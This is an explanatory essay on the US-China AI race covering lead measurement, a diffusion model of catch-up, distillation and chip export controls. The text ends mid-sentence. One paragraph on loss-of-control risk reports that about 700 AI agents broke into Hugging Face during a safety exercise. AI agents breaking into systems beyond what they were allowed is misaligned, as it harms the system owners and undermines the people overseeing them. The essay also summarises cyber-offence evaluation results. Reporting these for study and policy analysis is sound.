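# Racing Ahead Without Helping a Rival Catch Up: Leads, Leaks and Arms-Race Risk in AI

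## What the AI race is, and how far ahead the leader is

The AI race is the competition among companies and states to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. The phrase usually means the rivalry between the United States and China, because nearly all of the strongest systems come from these two countries and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength. The United States has the better models, but estimates of its lead from 2026 range from a couple of weeks to a year and a half. Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things and calling each of them the lead.

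The AI models in this race are programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the model on enormous amounts of text, code and practice problems, compare its output with what they wanted, and adjust the weights until the output improves. Training a model and answering users' questions both require compute, which means chips, data centres and electricity. Frontier models are the few most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

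Most leading American companies keep their models closed, so the weights stay on the company's servers and customers pay for access. Most leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. On the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House cyber diplomat, compared using a closed model to going to a restaurant and using an open one to getting the recipe. The comparison slightly overstates how much developers of open-weight models share, because they often withhold the training data that others would need to reproduce the model.

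### Three acts under one word

A country that wants to stay ahead can speed up its own work, slow down its rival's, or stop supplying the things its rival uses to catch up. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave Congress examples of all three in April 2026. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. The American spending is an example of speeding up, because it buys data centres and takes nothing away from Chinese laboratories.

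Restricting China's access to lithography machines slows China without improving American models. The Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and the first Trump administration acted to keep them out of China. Chinese factories now have to make their most advanced chips on older equipment that must pass over the same layer repeatedly, so more chips fail and each good one costs more.

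The clearest example of not supplying a rival is blocking distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Three leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have documented campaigns in which Chinese laboratories used networks of disguised accounts to collect answers from their models. American companies now share information to stop this. A Chinese laboratory that loses those accounts can still do all the research it can do by itself.

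Restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, in force since October 2022, work in two ways. They stop American firms from supplying an input that Chinese developers use directly, and they slow the developers' own research, because experiments need compute. Chan thinks the controls have had these effects in the near term.

These measures have different effects, though people in Washington tend to treat them as one. Faster American progress adds little to the lead if the results leak, and a ban on machines harms a rival's industry in a way that closing a few accounts does not. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, writes that policy people told her the United States should widen the gap through tighter export controls, measures against distillation and faster progress at home. When she asked how far ahead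 would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

### Points, months and percentages

Qian's question is hard to answer partly because a lead can be measured in several ways. The capability gap is the difference between the two sides' best systems on some scale of ability. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped advancing today.

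Suppose the leader scores 150 on some scale and the follower 138. The capability gap is 12 points, or 8 percent of the leader's score. If the leader has been gaining two points a month, it passed 138 six months ago, so the calendar lag is six months. If the leader now stops and the follower, with nothing new to copy, gains only one point a month, the follower needs a year to catch up. The same lead can therefore be described as 8 percent, six months or a year, depending on the measure.

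The lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. If the leader had been gaining four points a month, those 12 points would be a lag of only three months. A lag can therefore shorten while the gap in ability stays the same or even grows. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *On Kimi K3*, about a Chinese model from July 2026. He guessed that it was about six months behind, a shorter lag than its predecessors had, "but the months are denser now".

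Percentages are the least trustworthy of these figures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In late April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 on the index and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6. The difference is just under 5 percent, but it represents between six and seven months of progress at the rate the best score had been rising, which Epoch AI put at 14 points a year. The index also has no natural zero, so adding a thousand to every score would reduce the gap to less than 1 percent without any change in the models.

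This is reason enough to be wary of figures that suggest near parity. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by a state newspaper, put the gap at about 3 percent and called it the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cited an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, a gap of 28 percent. China did not fall that far behind in seven weeks; the percentages come from different scales and can't be compared.

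The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of unit. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, evaluated V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, the model matched American systems that were about two months old. On CAISI's own tests, it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old (CAISI, 2026). CAISI is not a neutral party, but its result deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because it fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, and developers could not have practised on two of them.

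### Estimates of the American lead

Epoch AI's index offers the longest comparison of the United States and China. Every model at its frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch's better-known figure, from May 2026, is smaller. Over the first five months of the year, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points. This isn't quite the gap between Chinese and American models, since OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its own closed, but it is a fair stand-in because the strongest open models in that period were Chinese. The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. Scores on the index carry statistical uncertainty, so Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled test results, and it counted an open model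 as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be the higher of the two, the lag grew to six months. Dividing 8 points by the yearly rise of 14 points gives nearly seven months, so four months is best read as the low end.

CAISI next evaluated GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of about six months. In cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, it matched an Anthropic model released only four months earlier. The gap varies far more between individual tests than these averages suggest. On high-school competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored between 95 and 99 percent, level with the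 best American models, because the problems have become too easy to distinguish them. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

Evaluators have studied the cyber gap most closely, since it bears directly on security. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the gap had narrowed. It put the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. By October, the findings listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The two organizations used different tests, so the figures do not prove that the gap widened again over the summer, but they give little reason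 to think it was about to disappear.

Kimi K3 shows how easily one release can mislead. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the model had overturned the accepted view of a six-to-eight-month lag. By mid-September it had slipped to ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A follower that releases a model just before the leader's next release can look nearly level. Epoch avoids this problem by averaging the daily lag.

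Harder tests had shown a larger gap from the start. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI had the model attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate set of 41 tasks on flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, the best American models gained the full ability to run their own code in an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. These are small samples from one field, and the simulated network had no defenders, but the results are hard to reconcile with a gap of two weeks.

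In late November, Ahmed reported that the lag might grow to as much as nine months. Together, the measurements put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind in 2026, and closer to nine on tests that developers could not prepare for.

### What public releases leave out

Outsiders can test only the models they are given, and several things distort the comparison. Developers tune their models towards public tests, and Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis, concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But outsiders often run open models through commercial hosts, some of which run them badly, and this makes the models look weaker than they are. CAISI avoided this problem by running the Chinese models on its own servers.

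Unreleased models are a larger unknown. Laboratories may hold back their strongest systems for safety or commercial reasons, or to keep competitors guessing. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes one such system, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. On the exploit test, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Mythos Preview 57, so counting the restricted model nearly doubles the gap. Comparing release dates can also understate the American lead. If an American company spends three months testing a finished model before selling it and a Chinese company publishes at once, the lag between releases is three months shorter than the lag between laboratories. Chinese developers may have unreleased systems of their own. But a company that wins users by publishing its weights has less reason to withhold a good model, so counting unreleased systems would probably widen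 the American lead, though nobody outside the laboratories can say by how much.

### Other contests

A country can have the best models without having the most users. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and Chan cites Airbnb, whose customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and attributed this to their low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance. Edelman hears from companies that dislike running Chinese models but do so anyway, at a twentieth of the price. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

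Manufacturing is a separate contest. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and American factories about 34,000, according to Froman's *China, the United States, and the AI Race*. Froman suspects that the two countries are pursuing different goals. Chan agrees, arguing that American laboratories are pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do essentially any mental work a human can, while Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. It is disputed whether Beijing is also trying to reach superintelligence first.

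It matters which contest people mean, because strength in one can be mistaken for strength in another. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and commentators often say this will give it an advantage at the frontier. Qian replies that electricity is of little use to a developer who lacks the chips to run on it. Her objection also applies to downloads and robots, which may decide who profits from AI but do not shorten a six-month lag in the best models. Edelman would answer that real power lies in spreading the technology through an economy. If so, the six-month lag matters less than Washington supposes.

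The competition carries two dangers, whichever contest turns out to matter most. The first is a runaway race, in which each side's effort raises the other's and neither can stop it alone. The second is that people lose control of the AI itself, so that systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct them any longer. Both governments take the second danger seriously enough that they agreed, after their summit in September 2026, to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. VOA links the plan to fears that an autonomous system could cause a crisis neither side intended, and notes that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face during a safety exercise that summer. Rivalry limits how far such cooperation can go. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to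 believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks.

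## How a lead grows and shrinks

Two countries that are both six months behind the leader could take different amounts of time to catch up if the leader stopped work. A country that had built nearly everything itself would catch up in about six months. A country that got most of its progress by copying the leader's methods and models would slow down as it ran out of things to copy, and might need a year. How a leader can protect its lead depends on which kind of follower it has.

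*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes this difference with a short mathematical model. The paper is a single-author preprint by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. It is mainly about agreements to pause AI development, but its account of leaders and followers does not depend on such agreements. Its numbers describe an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of what the United States and China can do.

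### Own research and diffusion

Gan splits the follower's progress into two parts. Own research is the progress the follower would make with no input from the leader. Diffusion is the progress it makes because the leader's knowledge, outputs or models reach it. Let *a* be the speed of the follower's own research, *G* the capability gap, and *d* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Then:

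follower's speed = a + dG

Diffusion moves a follower quickly when it is far behind and has a lot to copy, then slows as the follower catches up and less remains to copy. The follower's own research doesn't slow in this way. In the full model, it speeds up as the follower gains compute and better AI models to help its researchers, but Gan proves the main results with the research rate *a* held constant, which is easier to understand.

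Now suppose the leader advances at a steady speed *v*. Each month the gap grows by *v* and shrinks by a + dG. While the gap is small the leader pulls away, but a wider gap also gives the follower more to copy. Eventually the follower is moving as fast as the leader and the gap stops changing. This happens when v = a + dG, which gives:

resting gap = (v − a)/d

The gap moves towards its resting value, shrinking if it starts out wider and growing if it starts out narrower. If the leader advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research, the resting value is negative, so the follower eventually overtakes the leader.

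The catch-up time takes one more step. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed, a + dG. That speed drops as the gap closes, because diffusion has less to work with. It drops at the constant rate *d*, from a + dG at the moment of the halt to plain *a* when the gap reaches zero. The time anything takes to fall from one value to another at a constant rate is the natural logarithm of the ratio between them, divided by the rate:

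catch-up time = ln(1 + dG/a)/d

### What the leader gains from speed and from secrecy

The round numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Gan's paper. Suppose the leader gains 1 point of capability a month, the follower gains 0.2 points a month from its own research, and diffusion closes 2/15 of the gap, or about 13 percent, each month. The resting gap is then 0.8 divided by 2/15, which is 6 points. At the leader's pace of 1 point a month, that puts the follower six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up.

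| | Resting gap (points) | Resting lag (months) | Catch-up time from the resting gap (months) | Catch-up time from a gap of 6 points (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 6 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Leader's speed doubled | 13.5 | 6.75 | 17.3 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion halved | 12 | 12 | 24.1 | 16.5 |
| Follower's own research halved | 6.75 | 6.75 | 17.3 | 16.5 |

Doubling the leader's speed more than doubles the gap in points, but it adds less than a month to the lag. The wider gap gives the follower more to copy, so the follower speeds up until it also gains 2 points a month, even though its own research has not improved. The leader gets a modest benefit for twice the effort, since the follower would need 17 months to close the larger gap after a halt.

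Dividing the resting gap by the leader's speed gives the resting lag in months, (1 − a/v)/d. This lag can't exceed 1/d, which is 7.5 months in the example, however large *v* becomes. Increasing the leader's speed brings the lag closer to that limit, but only reducing diffusion raises the limit. Halving diffusion doubles the lag to 12 months and the catch-up time to 24. Halving the speed of the follower's own research has the same effect on the lag as doubling the leader's speed because, for a given rate of diffusion, the lag depends only on the ratio between the two speeds.

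The adjustment is slow and can look like failure at first. When the leader in the example doubles its speed, the calendar lag initially falls, because the follower is now working through levels the leader passed before it sped up, while diffusion is already making the follower faster. The lag drops to just under five months and takes a year to get back to six. Someone watching only the lag would conclude that the leader's extra effort was helping the follower. Reducing diffusion widens the lead from the start, but it takes more than ten months to achieve half of the eventual gain.

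These results bear on whether AI leads last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that they disappear within months, so governments that drop safety rules to go faster give up something permanent for something temporary. His evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Percentages of this kind are a poor guide, and the best Chinese models were still four to nine months behind in 2026. That fits a lead that settles at a steady size better than one that disappears. In either case, dropping safety rules to go faster looks like a weak policy. If diffusion is strong, a country that does so to double its speed extends its lead by a few weeks.

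### Why Gan's policy figures are smaller

In the example, halving diffusion eventually adds 12 months to the catch-up time. Gan reports that it adds only 2.9 months, because the paper's calculation gives the gap no time to grow. In every case, the calculation starts with a follower six months behind, changes one of the follower's sources of progress, and finds how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader halted right then.

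The last column of the table shows the same comparison using the simple formula. From a fixed gap of 6 points, halving diffusion adds 4.4 months instead of 12. The remaining difference arises because the follower's research accelerates. In Gan's full calibration, the follower's research capacity doubles every year, and better models make its research up to ten times as productive during the scenario. The follower's own research therefore closes more and more of the gap as diffusion fades, which limits the time it loses by having less to copy.

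Gan uses cuts to the follower's own research to represent restrictions on hardware, and cuts to diffusion to represent better protection of algorithms. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the catch-up time, and cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter adds 1.5. The cuts aren't equal, so comparing the 2.9 months added by cutting diffusion with the 1.3 doesn't show that secrecy works more than twice as well as hardware restrictions. Halving the growth of research capacity leaves the follower's starting speed unchanged and slows its research only later.

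In the simple model, a 1 percent cut in the rival's own research adds 1 percent of the current lag to the catch-up time. A 1 percent cut in diffusion adds 1 percent of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12, each cut adds 0.06 months, so a 10 percent cut in either source adds about 0.6 months. The effects are equal here because the lag is half the catch-up time. If the lag were four months and the catch-up time still 12, a cut in diffusion would add twice as much time as the same percentage cut in the rival's own research. If the lag were eight months, it would add half as much.

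The fixed-gap figures are more relevant to a government that expects to halt soon, because they show how much time it would have. If it expects the competition to run for years, the resting lag is more relevant, and diffusion matters far more there. Neither set of figures accounts for what the measures would cost or whether they could work, because Gan leaves both out of the model.

### How much of the follower's progress is borrowed

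In Gan's calibration, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Gan inferred this share, rather than measuring it, by assuming a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time and working out how much diffusion the follower would need for both to be true. The longer the catch-up time is relative to the lag, the more the follower must depend on diffusion. If speeds are constant and the catch-up time stays at 12 months, a four-month lag implies a share of 94 percent, and an eight-month lag implies 58 percent.

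Both assumptions come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It published no calculation for that estimate. The reason it gave was that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The reasoning is therefore circular, because the 81 percent is derived from a 12-month estimate that already assumes China borrows heavily. Gan's scenario also begins at a future date, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, so the 81 percent would not describe 2026 even if it were right.

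Gan's estimate that 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion may be too high. In the calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full-speed pace at the same level of capability. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so this pace implies that the follower has 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. The real gap seems smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and the essay uses a tenfold disadvantage as its working figure for developers with little compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should manage about 32 percent of its pace. In Gan's paper, a follower with 27 percent of the leader's pace gets 61 percent of its progress from diffusion, and one with 42 percent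 gets 41 percent. This suggests that, with a tenfold difference in compute, diffusion supplies a little over half of the follower's progress and a halted leader would have between eight and nine months instead of 12.

That is still a lot of borrowing, but there is independent reason to expect it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance at the frontier to training compute. If compute alone determined performance, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by about 20 months, the time the leader's compute takes to grow tenfold if it doubles every six months, as Gan assumes. The best Chinese models trail by four to nine months. The comparison is rough, because the tenfold figure covers whole company budgets, and the difference in compute behind individual models may be smaller. But something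 other than compute must still account for most of a year of the difference, and the candidates are methods that Chinese developers copied and methods they invented.

Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute invent new methods faster than their richer rivals, since testing an idea takes a lot of compute and the richer companies can outbid them for researchers. It finds it more plausible that they copy published or rumoured breakthroughs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers followed within months, some of them using a fraction of the compute. Training on a stronger model's outputs seemed to help most. Epoch AI guesses that this could cut the compute a developer needs severalfold,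 though probably not tenfold, and calls the evidence patchy.

People who work closely with these models tend to think that distillation gets too much credit for Chinese laboratories' progress. The White House said in April 2026 that China was distilling American models on an industrial scale, and Beijing called such claims baseless. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that the outputs of frontier models are a useful starting point but denies that Chinese laboratories would slow down much without them. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distilled examples help most early on, when a developer introduces a model to a new kind of problem. A long process of trial-and-error training follows, and as developers put more effort into it, the distilled examples account for less of the final result. Lambert also thinks that Anthropic's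 Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told the German broadcaster DW that Kimi's success owed a great deal to the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it.

The sceptics' evidence is compatible with a high figure for diffusion as a whole, because distillation is only one of its channels. A laboratory that never queries an American model can still read American research, hire people who have worked at American companies, or learn from a product launch that an approach works. But the evidence does make it less likely that blocking distillation alone would halve *d*.

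A single figure for a whole country also leaves out differences between its laboratories. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would temporarily set back the laboratories that rely on distillation. It expects independent ones to suffer most, because large technology companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data. Chinese developers also copy one another. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites people in the industry who say that DeepSeek publishes a base model close to the frontier and other Chinese laboratories make up the remaining distance through further training. This account is anecdotal, but copying between Chinese companies counts as China's own research in Gan's equation, and American secrecy could not stop it.

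Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that Chinese developers borrow a large part of their progress, but unlikely that they borrow four fifths of it. The difference changes the estimated catch-up time by several months. If a follower six months behind gets half its progress from diffusion, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of 8.3 months.

### Does diffusion really follow the gap?

The model's results all depend on the assumption that diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) is the best available test of this assumption. It uses ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 on LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. For 12 developers with enough releases, Raman, Fang and Chen compared each new model's improvement in categories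 such as coding and mathematics with how far the developer had previously trailed its best rival. A gap 10 points wider was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers, and their checks suggested that random noise in the ratings did not explain it.

The diffusion equation predicts the results so far. But a gap can be wide because the developer is weak or because its rival is strong, and diffusion should narrow it in both cases, since a stronger rival offers more to copy. When Raman and colleagues separated the two, they found that developers caught up where they themselves were weak, and not simply where a rival was unusually strong. Their own theory offers another explanation. Early improvements in any skill take less effort than later ones, so a weak developer gains quickly with ordinary effort. The gap then shrinks roughly in proportion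 to its size, even if no one copies anything.

If this is the main reason that followers catch up, part of what Gan counts as diffusion is the followers' own research, which secrecy would not reduce. The study can't settle the matter because it compares companies instead of countries, relies on people's votes for the answer they prefer, and covers a market in which everyone was improving at once. Still, it doesn't support the part of the equation that matters most to a leader trying to keep secrets.

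Diffusion might also work as a delay. Epoch AI points out that a developer who understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still need to train a model with it, which might take three months. Suppose a follower copies each of the leader's steps exactly six months later. If the leader doubles its speed, the lag stays at six months, much as in Gan's model. If the leader halts, the follower catches up six months later without slowing down near the end, so the leader does not get the extra half-year that Gan's calibration gives it.

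It is hard to tell these possibilities apart using past data. A lag that has averaged about seven months since 2023 fits a fixed delay as well as a fixed share of the gap, and so does the reproduction of AlphaFold 2. The two would produce different results only if the leader slowed down sharply, and no leader has done that for long enough to show which is right.

### Flows in the other direction, and secrecy

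In Gan's model, knowledge moves only from the leader to the follower, and stops moving if the follower gets ahead. In practice, the leader also learns from the follower. Epoch AI notes that companies with plenty of compute can copy those with little, especially when the smaller companies publish their models, and that researchers move in both directions. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes Western developers who build products by training Chinese open models further. As an investor, Sequoia has an interest in the market, but the pattern is unsurprising, because a developer that trails overall can still lead in some capabilities. Raman and colleagues found that some developers kept the same relative strengths and weaknesses in every quarter they studied.

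A leader that closes itself off may therefore slow its own work, but in the earlier example its lead would still grow. Suppose that strict secrecy halves diffusion to the follower but also slows the leader by a tenth. The resting lag would still rise from six months to 11.7 months, because the leader's pace affects it only weakly. The slowdown would hurt the leader in other ways, since everyone would get its next model later.

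A leader can also keep its work secret for a time by delaying release. Epoch AI expects that the richest companies could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or chosen customers. If the follower can copy only what the leader has released, then in the simple model each month of delay adds a month to the resting lag, so holding every model back for three months raises the lag from six months to nine. This works only if the methods stay secret along with the model.

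Secrecy may also change *d* over time for another reason. As companies use their own models to speed up their research, an unreleased model becomes a tool that the follower lacks. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that this speedup was noticeable but not yet decisive, and that it could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same. In the simple model, a leader that keeps accelerating still can't push the lag beyond 1/*d*, because diffusion grows along with the gap. The simple model is probably least reliable here, because it assumes that a follower can absorb any amount of new knowledge, however far ahead the leader gets.

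### What economists know about followers

Economists have long observed that followers have an advantage, because copying a working method costs less than discovering it and followers can skip the failed experiments. The equation they use for this is close to Gan's. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) gives a version in which a country that imports its AI instead of developing it closes some share of its distance from the world frontier each year. That share varies with how open the country is to trade and foreign investment, or with its absorptive capacity, meaning whether its industries and workers can use imported technology.

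Absorptive capacity explains why being far behind does not guarantee catching up quickly. Many poor countries have had the most to copy for decades but have copied little. Chinese laboratories have excellent engineers, so skill is unlikely to hold them back, but compute might. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Z.ai use much more of their compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they still have to find out much of what works for themselves, even when they learn from others.

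This weakens the division between a follower's own research and diffusion. A follower needs compute for both, so a shortage of chips could reduce *a* and *d* together. In the earlier example, halving both raises the resting lag from six months to 13.5 and the catch-up time from 12 months to nearly three years. Conversely, a follower with more chips could make better use of whatever leaks, and a leader that sold it chips would speed up its copying as well as its research.

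## Selling or withholding chips

A follower that buys advanced chips can run more experiments and train larger models. The chips contain none of the leader's algorithms or models, so the sale mainly adds to the follower's own research, the *a* in Gan's equation.

Under Gan's square-root rule, a follower that doubled its compute would do its own research about 41 percent faster. In the earlier example, this would eventually shorten the lag from six months to 5.4, and the time the follower would need to catch up with a halted leader from 12 months to 9.5. On these assumptions, chips affect the catch-up time much more than the lag that evaluators measure.

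Chan told Congress that Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind American ones despite the restrictions on chips. This is weak evidence that the restrictions have failed, because in the example, halving the follower's compute would increase the lag by less than two weeks but the catch-up time by more than two months.

Developers need advanced chips most for training. A large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so weak chips or slow connections delay the whole run. Running a finished model is easier to divide because different chips can serve different users, though a popular service still needs many chips. Chinese companies increasingly run their models on domestic chips, but most still train them on chips from Nvidia, the dominant American designer, as Goel reports in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. Huawei, China's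 leading chip designer, makes up for weaker chips by connecting hundreds of them into one system. Chan says these systems perform well but use more power than comparable American ones, which matters less in a country with plentiful electricity.

### Where governments can cut the supply

Nvidia and its American rival AMD design the most sought-after AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips using ASML's lithography machines. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent them out.

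The United States has intervened at every stage. It restricts sales of finished chips. The first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei and acted to keep ASML's best machines out of China. In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes this as an attempt to close loopholes. The second Trump administration restricted rentals in November 2026. American rules can reach foreign factories because every high-end chip has a direct or indirect connection to the United States, according to *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal commentary on the 2022 rules.

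A ban on selling Nvidia's chips to a company affects it when it builds its next data centre. A ban on selling chipmaking machines takes longer to have an effect, because factories keep the machines they already have, but it limits everything they make afterwards. Chan thinks China's main bottleneck in the near term is its capacity to manufacture advanced chips.

### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

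American policy once allowed China's chips to improve along with America's, as long as they stayed behind. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called this a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He rejected this approach in a September 2022 speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, arguing that advanced processors and memory were so fundamental to other technologies that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

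The two doctrines lead to different rules. Under a sliding scale, the government withholds the newest chips and releases older ones as better ones appear. A government that wants the largest possible lead keeps the limit fixed, so the chips China may buy fall further behind each year. Sullivan's aim also has no stopping point, and it leaves open Qian's question of how far ahead is enough.

The Commerce Department issued new controls three weeks later, on October 7. *The Illusion of Controls* (CNAS, 2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the controls were meant to freeze China's advanced chip production and supercomputing. They covered AI chips and the tools for making them, and they required American citizens and green-card holders to get permission to support certain chipmaking in China. That requirement drew much of the early attention, according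 to *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022). Sullivan had also praised controls as a way to impose costs on adversaries. China Daily (2022) accused Washington of weaponizing technology.

The first version of the rules defined restricted chips partly by how quickly they exchanged data with one another, so sellers could still offer powerful chips with slower connections. In October 2023 the department replaced that test with one based on performance density, the computing power per unit of chip area. It also extended licence requirements to 43 countries to catch goods that reached China through third parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, that complied with the new limits.

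### Permission to sell, reluctance to buy

The second Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 chip to China in the spring of 2025 and allowed them again that summer. Over the following months, Chinese officials discouraged, and in some cases banned, the country's leading technology companies from using the chip, according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*.

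In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China, in return for a 25 percent cut for the government. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia's best chips were still off limits, and the H200 was roughly 18 months behind them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). This policy was close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned. Trump later suggested that the United States could sell China Blackwell chips, Nvidia's next generation, in two or three years, once better ones had replaced them, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

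Under the rule, which took effect in January 2026, officials judged each application individually instead of presuming they would refuse it. The conditions in the Federal Register capped shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States, and required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). But Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* described ten cleared companies that held back from buying the chip after guidance from Beijing. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, told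 Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

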